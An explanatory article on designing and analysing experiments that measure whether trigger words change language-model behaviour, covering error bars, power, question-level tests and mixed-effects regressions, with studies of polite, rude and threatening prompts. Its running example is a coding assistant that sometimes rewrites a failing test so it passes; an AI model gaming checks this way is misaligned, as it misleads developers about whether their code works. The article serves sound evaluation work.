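# Experimental design for measuring trigger sensitivity in language models

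## What it means for a model to be sensitive to a trigger

A language model is sensitive to a trigger when a word, phrase or other feature of the prompt that should make no difference changes how the model behaves. Experimenters test for this by giving the model the same tasks with and without the suspected feature and counting how often a particular behavior occurs. The counts can be hard to interpret because a model's answers vary even when the prompt stays fixed, so two sets of runs will usually differ a little even if the feature has no effect.

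Suppose a developer asks a coding assistant to repair a faulty program. In most runs the assistant repairs it, but in some it rewrites the test that exposed the fault so that the test passes. The developer counts this as misbehavior. The assistant misbehaves in 10 of 50 runs (20%) when the request doesn't contain the word "urgent" and in 15 of 50 (30%) when it does.

The difference is 10 percentage points. Its standard error is, roughly, the typical distance between the difference that one such experiment measures and the difference that endless runs would give:

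√(0.20 × 0.80 / 50 + 0.30 × 0.70 / 50) ≈ 0.086, or 8.6 points.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a guide to the statistics of language-model tests, gives formulas for the standard error. A rate s measured on n independent observations has a standard error of √(s(1 − s)/n). The standard error of the difference between two independent rates is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. Halving the standard error therefore takes four times as many observations.

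The null hypothesis is that the word has no effect and the two underlying rates are equal. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one, in either direction, if the null hypothesis is true. Here the usual large-sample calculation gives about 0.25, so a developer who repeated the experiment many times with a word that has no effect would see a gap at least this large about one time in four. This does not mean that "urgent" has a 25% chance of having no effect. That probability also depends on how common real triggers are among words of this sort.

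A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate, which here means from about −7 to +27 points. About 95% of intervals built this way contain the true difference. The hundred runs are therefore compatible with the word slightly lowering the rate of misbehavior or more than doubling it.

### Why one prompt yields different answers

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. The software then usually samples the next token, which means drawing it at random according to those probabilities.

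*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example in which a customer-service agent has four possible next tokens: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification, or deny the request. Their scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. Each token's probability is exp(score/T) divided by the sum of exp(score/T) over all four tokens, where T is a setting called the temperature. At T = 1, the probabilities are about 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%. At T = 0.5, looking up the order rises to 87% and denial falls to about 0.1%. At T = 2, looking up the order falls to 45% and denial rises to about 8%. The scores are the same in all three cases, so changing the temperature alone can make a behavior rare or fairly common.

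The model then adds the chosen token to the text and computes its next scores from the result. One early draw can therefore change the rest of the answer, and in an agent that uses tools it can lead to a different action. The assistant's 20% rate of misbehavior is a property of the model, prompt and settings together, and you can learn very little about it from a single answer.

A model's answers to the same prompt can vary even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most probable token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 technical post by the AI company Thinking Machines, identifies server load as the main cause. A busy server processes requests in larger batches, and the batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes the rounding. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*,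 small rounding differences in early tokens can grow into different chains of thought in models that reason at length before answering. On some current models, experimenters cannot choose the temperature at all. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, for example, lists temperature among the settings that developers should omit.

Another reason to leave the temperature unchanged is statistical. Miller advises against lowering it to reduce noise, because doing so can shift the average score and widen the differences between questions. Suppose a model's first token determines whether it misbehaves. If a trigger word raises the probability of misbehavior from 20% to 30%, the most probable token is the good one in both conditions, so the effect disappears at temperature zero. If the word raises the probability from 45% to 55%, the misbehavior rate at temperature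 zero rises from 0% to 100%.

### What fifty runs can detect

Experimenters conventionally reject the null hypothesis when the p-value falls below 0.05. A false positive, or Type I error, means rejecting it when the word has no effect, and the threshold limits this to about 5% of such tests. A false negative, or Type II error, means failing to reject it when the word does have an effect. Power is the probability of avoiding a false negative when the effect has a stated size.

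For the coding assistant, with a true baseline rate of 20%, the standard formulas give these figures:

| True rate with the word | Power with 50 runs per condition | Runs per condition for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9% | about 1,090 |
| 30% | 21% | about 290 |
| 40% | 59% | about 80 |

If "urgent" raised misbehavior from 20% to 30%, the experiment with 50 runs per condition would miss it about four times in five, so its p-value of 0.25 is weak evidence either way. Low power also exaggerates the effects that the experiment does detect. Only gaps of about 17 points or more reach significance, so if it detects a true effect of 10 points, it overstates that effect by more than half. Experiments of this size are not unusual in the field. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing test results, includes a power calculator because earlier work had found standard test sets too small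 for many of the effects that papers report as significant.

### The trigger effect as an average over tasks

The coding example so far involves one request, but most experiments use many. A task is one question or assignment given to the model, with or without the trigger. A wording is one way of phrasing a task or trigger, so "fix this bug" and "please repair the error below" are two wordings of one task. A run is one response sampled from the model for one exact prompt. The baseline is the condition without the trigger.

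Each exact prompt has its own probability of producing the behavior. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026) estimate this probability from repeated runs. A few runs give only a rough estimate. If ten runs show no misbehavior, and every rate was considered equally likely beforehand, their method's 95% range still includes rates up to about 24%.

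The trigger effect is then the average, over all tasks, of

p(behavior with the trigger) − p(behavior without the trigger).

The subtraction happens within each task, before averaging. The assistant is more likely to cheat on some programs than on others, and comparing results on the same program removes much of that variation. Miller calculates that when two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.5 across questions, pairing them by question cuts the variance of the estimated difference by a third, without requiring more scores.

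An average can also hide sensitivity. If "urgent" raises misbehavior by 40 points on one task and lowers it by 40 points on another, the trigger effect averaged over the two tasks is zero, although the model is clearly sensitive to the word. Kher and colleagues therefore consider summaries besides the mean, such as the worst single prompt or the number of prompts whose rate passes a threshold. These may matter more to anyone worried about a rare but serious failure.

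### Three claims of different reach

"The word changes the model's behavior" can mean three things, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

The narrowest claim is that the word has an effect on these exact prompts. The only uncertainty in this claim comes from sampling, and more runs reduce it.

A broader claim is that the word has an effect on tasks of this kind in general, including untested ones. The tasks in the experiment are then a sample from a larger population, so the choice of tasks becomes another source of error. *New Report*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, makes the same distinction for ordinary tests of ability. It calls performance on a fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the wider universe of similar questions "generalized accuracy". The confidence intervals for generalized accuracy are wider, and some pairs of models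 that differ significantly in benchmark accuracy do not differ significantly in generalized accuracy.

The opening numbers show how much the two claims can differ. Suppose the 50 runs in each condition were ten runs on each of five tasks. The word made no difference on four tasks, and on the fifth it raised misbehavior from one run in ten to six in ten. That one task accounts for the whole increase from 10 to 15 misbehaving runs. With enough additional runs, the developer could measure the average effect of 10 points on these five tasks as precisely as it liked. As an estimate for coding tasks in general, however, that average would still have a standard error of about 10 points, because the five task effects (50, 0, 0, 0 and 0) differ so much, and only more tasks would reduce it. Miller gives a milder example with 198 questions, in which collecting ten answers per question instead of one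 lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. By the same formula, even unlimited answers would lower it only to about 6.6.

The broadest claim is about a category of words, for instance that language conveying urgency makes the assistant cheat. "Urgent" is one member of that category, along with "deadline", "immediately" and "as soon as possible". A result for one word is weak evidence about the whole category, just as a result for one task is weak evidence about coding in general. Even ten thousand runs with "urgent" on a thousand tasks would not show whether urgency or something peculiar to that word causes the cheating. The experimenter needs to test a sample of words from the category and measure how much their effects vary.

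### Four ways a false trigger arises

Sampling noise can produce a gap even when the model behaves identically in both conditions. For example, a chatbot might give risky medical advice in 6 of 50 runs without the word "please" and 12 of 50 with it, then in 9 of 50 for each when the experiment is repeated. Sampling noise is the only one of the four problems that more runs on the same prompts will fix.

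An unlucky choice of tasks can make an effect on a few unusual cases look general. Suppose an experimenter tests the word "hospital" on six database assignments, two of which happen to involve personal records. The model refuses those two more often when the word appears, but the word makes no difference on the other four. On sixty further assignments, few of which involve people, the word has almost no effect. A related mistake is to count several wordings of one assignment as separate tasks, which makes the sample look larger than it is. Miller measured the effect of this kind of error on a reading test that asks several questions about each passage. The standard error was 0.44 points when the questions were treated as independent and 1.34 when the analysis allowed for the shared passages. The problem seems to be widespread. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language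 Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical testing pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

Adding a trigger word to a prompt may also change something else. Suppose the developer adds "This is urgent, so keep it brief" and sees more tampering with tests. The request for brevity may be the cause, since rewriting a test takes fewer lines than repairing a program. Even without that request, the added sentence makes the prompt longer and moves the instructions further from the end. If the word is not the cause, a larger experiment would only make the wrong conclusion look more certain by shrinking the p-value. The experimenter has to change the design, for example by adding a neutral sentence of the same length and form to the baseline.

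The last source is a search over many words. Suppose a researcher tries 200 words, none of which has any effect, and compares each with its own 50 baseline runs. At the 0.05 threshold, about ten of them will look like triggers. If the true rate of misbehavior is 25% throughout, the largest gap will typically be about 24 points, more than twice the gap for "urgent" in the opening example. A report that mentions only this word would look like strong evidence. The p-value is correct for a word chosen in advance, but much too low for a word chosen because it had the largest gap of 200, so *evalci* applies its corrections across every comparison the user ran. Another safeguard is to test the selected word again with a fresh set of runs, since a gap that came from the search will usually shrink toward zero.

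## Rude and polite prompts, and what repeated runs can show

The correct answer to a multiple-choice question doesn't depend on how politely someone asks it, so a rude or polite opening sentence is a simple trigger to test. Several groups have tried this on chat models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, and they disagree about whether rudeness raises or lowers accuracy. They also disagree about whether to count each question or each run through the whole set as one observation, which can determine whether a result looks significant.

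### Fifty questions in five tones

Dobariya and Kumar (2025), in *Mind Your Tone*, had ChatGPT write 50 questions in mathematics, science and history. They made five versions of each by changing the opening. One very polite opening was "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" and one very rude opening was "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" The neutral baseline had no opening. They sent every version to GPT-4o ten times and asked for only the letter of the answer.

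Accuracy rose steadily with rudeness, from 80.8% for very polite prompts to 84.8% for very rude ones. To test the differences, Dobariya and Kumar calculated the accuracy of each of the ten runs per tone and compared the tones with paired t-tests, which divide an average difference by its standard error. Eight of the ten comparisons had p-values below 0.05, and the p-value for very polite against very rude rounded to zero.

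In February 2026 they gave the same questions to GPT-4o again, and Dobariya and Kumar (2026), in a second paper called *Mind Your Tone*, report quite different results:

| Tone | Accuracy, 2025 | Accuracy, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Very polite | 80.8% | 82.2% |
| Polite | 81.4% | 81.8% |
| Neutral | 82.2% | 80.4% |
| Rude | 82.8% | 80.6% |
| Very rude | 84.8% | 82.6% |

The gap between very rude and very polite prompts shrank from 4 points to 0.4. Very polite prompts were significantly worse than neutral ones in 2025 (p = 0.0024) but significantly better in 2026 (p = 0.023).

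An unchanged model should show the same effect on the same 50 questions. OpenAI may have changed the model or the system that serves it between the two experiments, in which case each result could be correct for its date. Or ten runs made close together may vary less than runs spread over weeks, in which case the t-tests would have understated the noise. Either way, the 2025 result was a poor guide to how GPT-4o would respond to rudeness a few months later.

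### Two questions out of fifty

Each question on a 50-question test is worth 2 points, so a 4-point difference is only two questions. With steps this large, we can infer much about the individual runs from the published averages and ranges. In the 2025 study, six of the very polite runs must have had 40 correct answers and the other four 41. Every very rude run had 41, 42 or 43. Such steady totals suggest that GPT-4o answered nearly every question the same way each time.

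The t-test compares the 4-point gap with the variation between runs. The standard error works out to about 0.6 points, so the gap was roughly six standard errors wide. But every run used the same 50 questions, so the variation between runs can't be used to estimate how the gap would change with 50 other questions.

Ecologists call this kind of mistake pseudoreplication. A botanist who measures two plants of different species ten times each has twenty measurements but only two plants. The measurements can show very precisely that one plant is taller, but not that its species is taller.

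McNemar's test treats the question as the unit of analysis instead. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki et al., 2026) uses it to compare two versions of a model, and it works equally well for two versions of a prompt. The analyst counts the questions that the model gets right only with the trigger and those it gets right only without it, and ignores questions with the same result in both conditions. If the trigger has no effect, each remaining question is equally likely to have changed in either direction. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the one observed.

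If two questions changed from wrong to right under very rude prompts and none changed the other way, p = 0.5, because two changes that are equally likely to go either way will match half the time. If three questions improved and one got worse, the net gain is still two, but p rises to 0.625. Further changes in both directions raise it more, so a net gain of two questions can never give a p-value below 0.5. The smallest number of changes that can bring p below 0.05 is six, all in the same direction, which is a gap of 12 points on a 50-question test.

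This version of the test scores each question once per tone, as right or wrong. An analyst could instead use each question's average score over ten runs, which preserves more detail. The conclusion would probably be the same here. If two questions went from always wrong to always right and the other 48 did not change, a t-test on the 50 question averages would give a p-value of about 0.16.

The analyst must not enter every run into McNemar's test as a separate observation. Two questions that change in each of ten runs would then count as twenty changes, all in one direction, and the p-value would drop from 0.5 to about 0.000002. Kübler and colleagues point out that if reruns merely repeat the first result, this procedure can make the p-value arbitrarily small. They instead average the runs within each question, then randomly reverse the sign of each question's difference many thousands of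 times and count how often the overall average is at least as large as the observed one.

When a study collects many answers per prompt, treating each answer as independent can greatly inflate the effective sample size. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats a prompt, its paraphrases and all the answers to them as one unit. For one of its measurements, treating each row of data as independent would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold.

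### How tasks and runs contribute to the error

An estimated trigger effect has two sources of error, which a short derivation can separate. Suppose an experiment runs each of N tasks R times in each condition. On task i, the model shows the behavior at rate pᵢ without the trigger and qᵢ with it, so the true effect on that task is qᵢ − pᵢ.

By the earlier formula for the difference between two rates, the measured effect on task i varies around the true effect with a variance of

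[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)] / R.

Let W be the average of the expression in square brackets over all tasks, and let B be the variance of the true effects from task to task. The measured effect on a randomly chosen task then has a variance of B + W/R. Averaging over N independently chosen tasks divides this by N:

variance of the estimated trigger effect = B/N + W/(N × R).

More tasks reduce both terms, but more runs reduce only the second. Suppose the true effects have a standard deviation of 20 points across tasks, so B = 0.04, and the behavior occurs at a rate of about 20% in both conditions, so W is about 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32. The standard errors are then:

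| Tasks | Runs per task in each condition | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 8.5 points |
| 50 | 10 | 3.8 points |
| 50 | 100 | 2.9 points |
| 50 | unlimited | 2.8 points |
| 500 | 1 | 2.7 points |

Going from one run per task to ten is clearly worthwhile, but going from ten to a hundred takes 4,500 more runs per condition and reduces the error by less than a point. The two terms are equal when R = W/B, which is eight runs here, and well beyond that, extra runs barely reduce the error. Running 500 tasks once each takes as many runs as running 50 tasks ten times, but gives a smaller error than 50 tasks could with unlimited runs.

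Additional runs helped even less in the 2025 tone experiment. If two of the 50 questions changed completely, B was about 0.04, and the steady totals imply that W was only about 0.02. The between-question term then contributes 2.8 points of standard error and the run term 0.6, but the run-level t-test included only the run term. With both terms, the standard error was about 2.9 points for ten runs per question and would have been about 3.5 for a single run.

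An analyst can get the right standard error without estimating B and W separately, because the variance of the N measured task differences, divided by N, already includes both terms. So it's enough to average the runs within each task and treat each task as one observation.

B matters only when the claim extends to other tasks. For a claim about the tested tasks alone, the standard error is the square root of W/(N × R). Dobariya and Kumar's t-tests apply to this narrower kind of claim. Their ten runs give good evidence that accuracy differed between tones for their 50 questions on the version of GPT-4o they used.

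Estimates of B and W from earlier studies support different conclusions about how much repetition helps. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, tested 16 models on 99 programming problems, with five runs per problem under each of two prompts. On average, a model either passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of problems. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval for the median model's score by only 14%. Treating a model's 495 runs under one prompt as independent gave an interval about half as wide as it should be for a claim about new problems, and about twice as wide as it should be for a claim about the same 99.

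Those figures are for the scores of single models. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared pairs of models on the same questions and found that variation between runs usually exceeded the variation between questions that remained after pairing. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, a typical pair of models had to differ by 11 points to reach significance in an unpaired comparison and by 8 in a paired one. Combining pairing with averaging over many runs lowered this to between 2 and 4 points. A trigger experiment is also a paired comparison, so repeated runs can help detect smaller effects if the trigger has a similar effect on every task.

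Two or three runs per task in a pilot give a rough idea of B and W. After that, the best number of runs depends on cost. Zhou and colleagues derive a formula for a single score, and with two conditions it becomes

R = √[(W/B) × (cost of a new task) / (2 × cost of a run)].

With the values in the table above, W/B is 8. If writing and checking a new task takes as many resources as 16 runs, eight runs per condition is best. If new tasks take almost no resources, it's better to run each one once and keep adding tasks.

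### Larger sets of questions

For their second paper, Dobariya and Kumar also took 570 questions from MMLU, a standard test of knowledge in 57 subjects. They added a sycophantic tone, which showers the model with praise, and a threatening one, which tells it that a wrong answer will mean its destruction. They again ran every version ten times. The average accuracies for five of the seven tones were:

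| Model | Neutral | Very polite | Very rude | Sycophantic | Threatening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 81.0% | 81.2% | 80.8% | 79.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 82.4% | 80.3% | 78.0% | 78.1% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 89.8% | 90.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 70.9% | 72.6% | 67.0% | 60.5% | 64.2% |

Some of these effects are far too large to be explained by the choice of questions. Threats lowered GPT-5-nano's accuracy by 11 points, or about 63 of the 570 questions. Dobariya and Kumar again tested this on run accuracies, but the effect is also significant when questions are the unit of analysis. A paired test on questions is weakest when many questions change in both directions, yet even if threats had changed the result on all 570, a net loss of 63 would give a p-value below 0.01.

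For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, sycophantic prompts lowered accuracy by 10.4 points compared with neutral ones, threats by 6.7 and very rude openings by 3.9. All three differences remained significant in McNemar's test, which compares the answers question by question, after Holm's correction for multiple comparisons.

The gain of 1.3 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash under threats is harder to judge. The p-value from ten run accuracies was 0.004, but the gain amounts to seven or eight questions. McNemar's test would give a p-value of about 0.008 if eight questions improved and none got worse, but about 0.2 if 20 improved and 12 got worse. Run accuracies alone can't show which of these happened.

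The four models therefore respond to threats differently, and so far nobody knows why. Dobariya and Kumar suggest that tone may lead a model to use different modes of reasoning, and that hostile prompts may trigger safety checks in GPT-5-nano, but they describe these modes as speculative. Their threats also used only a handful of sentences, so the results, though strong evidence about those sentences, are weaker evidence about threats in general.

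*Does Tone Change the Answer?* (Cai, Shen and colleagues, December 2025) used the question as its unit of analysis throughout. The study tested GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout on 1,446 questions from six subjects, using a very polite and a very rude opening from Dobariya and Kumar's first experiment. It averaged ten runs for each question and calculated confidence intervals from the differences between questions.

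The largest effect in any subject was 3.2 points. Four of the 54 comparisons were significant at the 0.05 level, and chance alone would produce about three. Cai and colleagues did not correct for the number of comparisons. Where very rude prompts made a difference, they mostly lowered accuracy slightly, the reverse of the 2025 result for GPT-4o. The rude sentence was the same in both studies, so the reversal must come from the models, the questions or noise.

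Repeated runs are still useful in a study of this size. *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026) lists GPT-4o's accuracy in each of ten runs on 570 questions. With very polite prompts, accuracy ranged from 87.7% to 89.8%, while the averages for three courteous tones were all between 88.5% and 88.7%. Running each tone only once could easily have produced a gap of a point or more between tones with nearly identical averages.

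### Large effects on single questions

In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton School (2025) used repeated runs to study individual questions. They asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each of 198 graduate-level science questions 100 times per prompt. One prompt began "Please answer the following question" and another began "I order you to answer the following question".

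They counted how many questions each model got right in at least 51, at least 90 or all 100 of the runs. For GPT-4o, the two prompts differed by at most 4 percentage points on these measures, and none of the differences was significant. GPT-4o mini showed one significant difference, with "please" scoring 6.6 points higher on the 51-run measure. The differences on single questions were much larger for GPT-4o, whose accuracy was 61 points higher with "please" on one question and 63 points higher with "I order" on another.

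These are the largest of 198 differences, so some of their size comes from selection. Suppose the wording has no effect and the model answers every question correctly half the time. The difference between two sets of 100 runs then has a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 100) ≈ 0.071, or 7.1 points.

The largest of 198 such differences is typically about 2.9 standard errors, or roughly 20 points. It would be smaller if the model got some questions right almost always or almost never, because results on those questions vary less. Chance therefore can't plausibly explain swings of 60 points. Meincke and colleagues list the ten largest differences in each direction, and all twenty exceed 20 points. Seventeen would remain significant if the 0.05 threshold were divided by 198.

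So GPT-4o was sensitive to the wording on at least some questions, although the effects largely canceled out in the average. The run is the right unit of analysis here because each claim concerns a single question. The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. If the runs for one prompt all took place under different server conditions from the runs for the other, some of the difference could come from the server. Alternating the prompts would guard against this.

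The later Wharton reports used only 25 runs per question, which makes their single-question results much weaker. *I'll pay you or I'll kill you* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested threats, offers of money and other appeals on five models, and reports swings from −28 to +36 points on individual questions from the same set of 198. But with 25 runs per prompt, the standard error of the difference between two prompts is 14 points for a question near 50%, and the largest difference that chance typically produces across the 198 questions rises to about 41 points. Some of the reported swings may be real, but chance could also produce swings of this size.

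Average effects in that study were mostly small, with a few exceptions. A prompt written as an email, warning that the model would be shut down if it failed, sharply lowered the accuracy of two Gemini models on a set of engineering questions. Reading the answers showed why, as the models were responding to the email instead of answering the question. Another prompt, about earning money for a mother's cancer treatment, raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy on those questions by almost 10 points but had no comparable effect on other models.

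Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Playing Pretend*, found a similar pattern when they told six models to act as experts. The instruction rarely improved average accuracy. When Gemini 2.5 Flash had to play an expert in an unrelated field, it refused to answer in about 10 of 25 runs per question, usually citing a lack of relevant expertise. A drop in accuracy can come from refusals or distraction as well as from worse reasoning, and researchers can't tell which from the score alone.

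### When repeated runs differ, and when they don't

The "please" experiment ran at temperature zero, but the answers varied. With one of the standard prompts, GPT-4o answered 35 of the questions correctly in most, but not all, of the hundred runs.

Thinking Machines traced this variation to server load. It sent one prompt to a large open-weight model 1,000 times at temperature zero and received 80 different answers, a result cited in *GYROval* (2026). With software that removes the influence of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. Companies that sell access to their models generally don't guarantee identical answers, partly because such measures slow the servers.

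Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, found no sign that setting the temperature to zero made results more repeatable. They asked 205 models to count identical items in longer and longer lists, and recorded the length at which each model began to miscount more often than not. They repeated the test five times on ten models. Nine of these offer no control over temperature, and the tenth, Claude Sonnet 4.6, ran at zero. For Sonnet, that length ranged from 370 to 424 items, the widest relative spread of the ten.

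McNemar's test handles this kind of noise well. When Kübler and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B twice with identical settings, its score changed on 328 of 5,000 mathematics problems. It did worse on 162 of these and better on 166, which gives a p-value of about 0.9. An analyst who looked only at the number of changed answers might have concluded that the model had changed.

Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, by contrast, gave effectively the same answers in all ten of Dobariya and Kumar's runs, even though they had left the temperature at its default. They suspect that the model somehow keeps its state between requests, but a server that returned stored answers to repeated prompts would produce the same pattern. With no variation between runs, a run-level t-test has a standard error of zero and cannot be computed, so they used McNemar's test for this model.

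The explanation affects how much the ten runs reveal. If the model is truly deterministic, W is zero and one run is enough to show its behavior on a given prompt. If the server returns stored answers, the ten runs are copies of a single random draw and the error is the same as with R = 1. A test on questions is valid in both cases because it counts each question once. On the 50-question set, Flash Lite scored 84% with neutral prompts and 92% with very rude ones. The difference is four questions, so McNemar's test gives a p-value of at least 0.125 no matter how many times the experimenters repeat the run.

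## Statistical models for tasks, wordings and trigger words

Averaging the runs within each task works well for one trigger and many unrelated tasks. But suppose an evaluator tests 20 politically sensitive terms on 50 coding tasks, with three wordings of each task. The language model may write worse code for some terms, tasks and wordings, and a single average per task mixes these differences together. A mixed-effects regression can estimate them separately. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) recommended such regressions for AI evaluations in 2025, as did the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026.

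### A regression for a trigger experiment

The regression adds effects to the log-odds of a behavior instead of its probability, so the predicted probability can never fall below 0% or rise above 100%. If a behavior has probability p, its log-odds are the natural logarithm of its odds, p/(1 − p). A probability of 20% has log-odds of −1.39, and a probability of 50% has log-odds of 0.

For a run on task i, in wording j of that task, with trigger word k, the regression is

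log-odds of the behavior = a + tᵢ + wᵢⱼ + x × (b + cᵢ + dₖ),

where x is 1 if the prompt contains the trigger word and 0 in the baseline.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| a | Log-odds of the behavior on a typical task without a trigger (the intercept) |
| tᵢ | How far task i lies above or below that level |
| wᵢⱼ | How far wording j shifts the level for task i |
| b | Average effect of the trigger words |
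| cᵢ | How far the trigger effect on task i differs from the average |
| dₖ | How far the effect of word k differs from the average |

The terms a and b are fixed effects, meaning single unknown numbers. The other four are random effects. The regression assumes that each kind of deviation follows a normal distribution centered on zero, and it estimates that distribution's variance. Deviations in the starting level (t and w) are called random intercepts, and deviations in the effect of the trigger (c and d) are called random slopes. Run-to-run variation needs no separate term, because a behavior with a 20% probability will appear in some runs and not in others.

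For the coding assistant that cheats in 20% of runs normally and 30% with a trigger word, a is −1.39 and b is 0.54. On a task where cheating is easier, with t = 1, the trigger raises the rate from about 40% to 54%. On a task with a 2% baseline, the same b raises the rate only to 3.4%. The trigger effect in percentage points therefore depends on the baseline, even when the effect in log-odds is constant. To report the effect in points, the evaluator calculates the predicted rate with and without the trigger for each task and averages the differences.

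The variance of t is often large, but it barely changes the estimated trigger effect if every task appears in both conditions. The variance of w shows how much a measured rate depends on phrasing. If it is large, the evaluator must use the same wordings with and without the trigger, or differences between wordings will look like trigger effects.

The variance of c plays the same role as the between-task term in the earlier formula for tasks and runs, so it determines how many tasks the experiment needs.

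The variance of d shows whether the effect belongs to the whole category or to particular words. Suppose the average effect, b, is 0.54. If the standard deviation of d is 0.2, more than 99% of the words in the category raise the rate of the behavior. If it is 1, only about 71% do, and the rest lower it. "Politically sensitive terms make the model cheat" is a fair description of only the first case, even though the average effect is the same in both.

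Many published analyses include random intercepts but no random slopes. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) studies models that abandon correct medical answers under pressure from the user. It uses a random intercept for each question and each model, but assumes that a given kind of pressure has the same effect on every question. *Propensity Inference* (2026), a study of what makes models misbehave, similarly holds the effects of its factors constant across test environments, though a footnote suggests that letting them vary would be more principled.

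If a slope varies across tasks or words and the model leaves that variation out, the standard error of b will be too small for claims about new tasks or words. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises researchers to add varying slopes when the condition varies within items, unless the software then fails to find a stable solution.

A still fuller regression would let each word have a different effect on each task. With 50 tasks and 20 words, that adds 1,000 deviations. *DEPART* (2026), a study of 7 models in 54 languages on about 18 benchmarks, had hundreds of similar combinations. It treated their deviations as random because separate fixed effects would have been unstable. It omitted the three-way combinations of model, language and benchmark because each had only one observation, so the regression could not have distinguished a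 real deviation from noise.

Evaluators who only want the average effect can use generalized estimating equations, a simpler method that fits an ordinary logistic regression and then corrects the standard errors for the correlation between answers to the same prompt. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) used it on 23,874 responses to 199 harmful prompts and estimated a correlation of 0.45. With that correlation, the responses estimate an overall rate only about as precisely as 440 independent responses would. The method doesn't estimate how much the effect varies between words, which evaluators running a trigger experiment often need to know.

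### How the government proposals performed

In the NIST report AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommend mixed-effects regressions for analyzing benchmarks. They tested the approach on simulated data and on 22 language models, using three benchmarks that cover graduate-level science, difficult reasoning problems and knowledge in several languages.

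The usual standard error, the standard deviation of the scores divided by √n, is valid for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy, which covers only the questions in the test. For generalized accuracy, the regression gave estimates similar to plain averages but with narrower confidence intervals. The narrower intervals depend on assumptions about the questions, some of which the evaluator can check against the data.

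The regression also shows how much of the variation comes from differences between questions and how much from differences between runs. NIST compares two sets of reasoning problems on which a group of models averaged about 83%. One set has questions about small tables of data, and the other has questions about whether an argument is logically valid. On the table problems, the models were fairly consistent from run to run, but some questions were much harder than others. On the logic problems, the models were less consistent on each question, and the questions differed less in difficulty. Extra runs would therefore help more on the logic problems, and extra questions would help more on the table problems.

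AISI's proposal adds Bayesian statistics. The analyst first gives every unknown quantity a prior distribution, which expresses how plausible its possible values are before the experiment. The analyst then uses the data to update this to a posterior distribution, and the range that holds 95% of the posterior probability serves as a confidence interval. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) present software for this and recommend it especially for tests with fewer than 20 observations. They argue that such tests are increasingly common because a single task for an AI agent can use hundreds of dollars' worth of tokens.

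The HiBayES paper tests its method in three settings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. The plain average over all answers is about 78%, because most of the questions were about reasoning, while the HiBayES estimate of overall performance was midway between the two domains. This difference comes mainly from how the domains are weighted, and an analyst could also weight them equally without a hierarchical regression. In a comparison of Claude with GPT-4o on four benchmarks, HiBayES and ordinary t-tests led to much the same conclusions.

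The third setting is closest to a trigger experiment. It had 11,650 attempts by four models at 165 agent tasks, some with different levels of reasoning effort. On most tasks, the models either always succeeded or always failed. Luettgau and colleagues therefore used a beta-binomial regression, which draws separate success rates from a distribution that can have many values near 0% and 100%. It fitted the data better than an ordinary binomial regression. More reasoning effort helped o3-mini at every difficulty level and o1 on all but the hardest tasks.

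One of their rules for interpreting the results is unsafe. They conclude that two models perform equally well if the narrower 95% interval lies entirely inside the wider one, but a wide interval may only reflect a lack of data. Suppose a model misbehaves in 200 of 1,000 baseline runs and in 5 of 20 runs with a trigger. The 95% interval with the trigger is about 11% to 47%, which contains the baseline interval. An evaluator following the rule would conclude that the rates are equal, although the trigger might have doubled the rate. To support a claim of no effect, the evaluator should calculate an interval for the difference between the rates and check that it excludes every effect large enough to matter.

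The cluster bootstrap is a simpler alternative to these regressions. The computer draws tasks at random from the experiment, with replacement, until it has as many as the experiment had. It keeps all the runs for each task it draws, recalculates the trigger effect, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form a 95% confidence interval. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) also describes a hierarchical bootstrap, which redraws the runs within each task as well and usually gives wider intervals.

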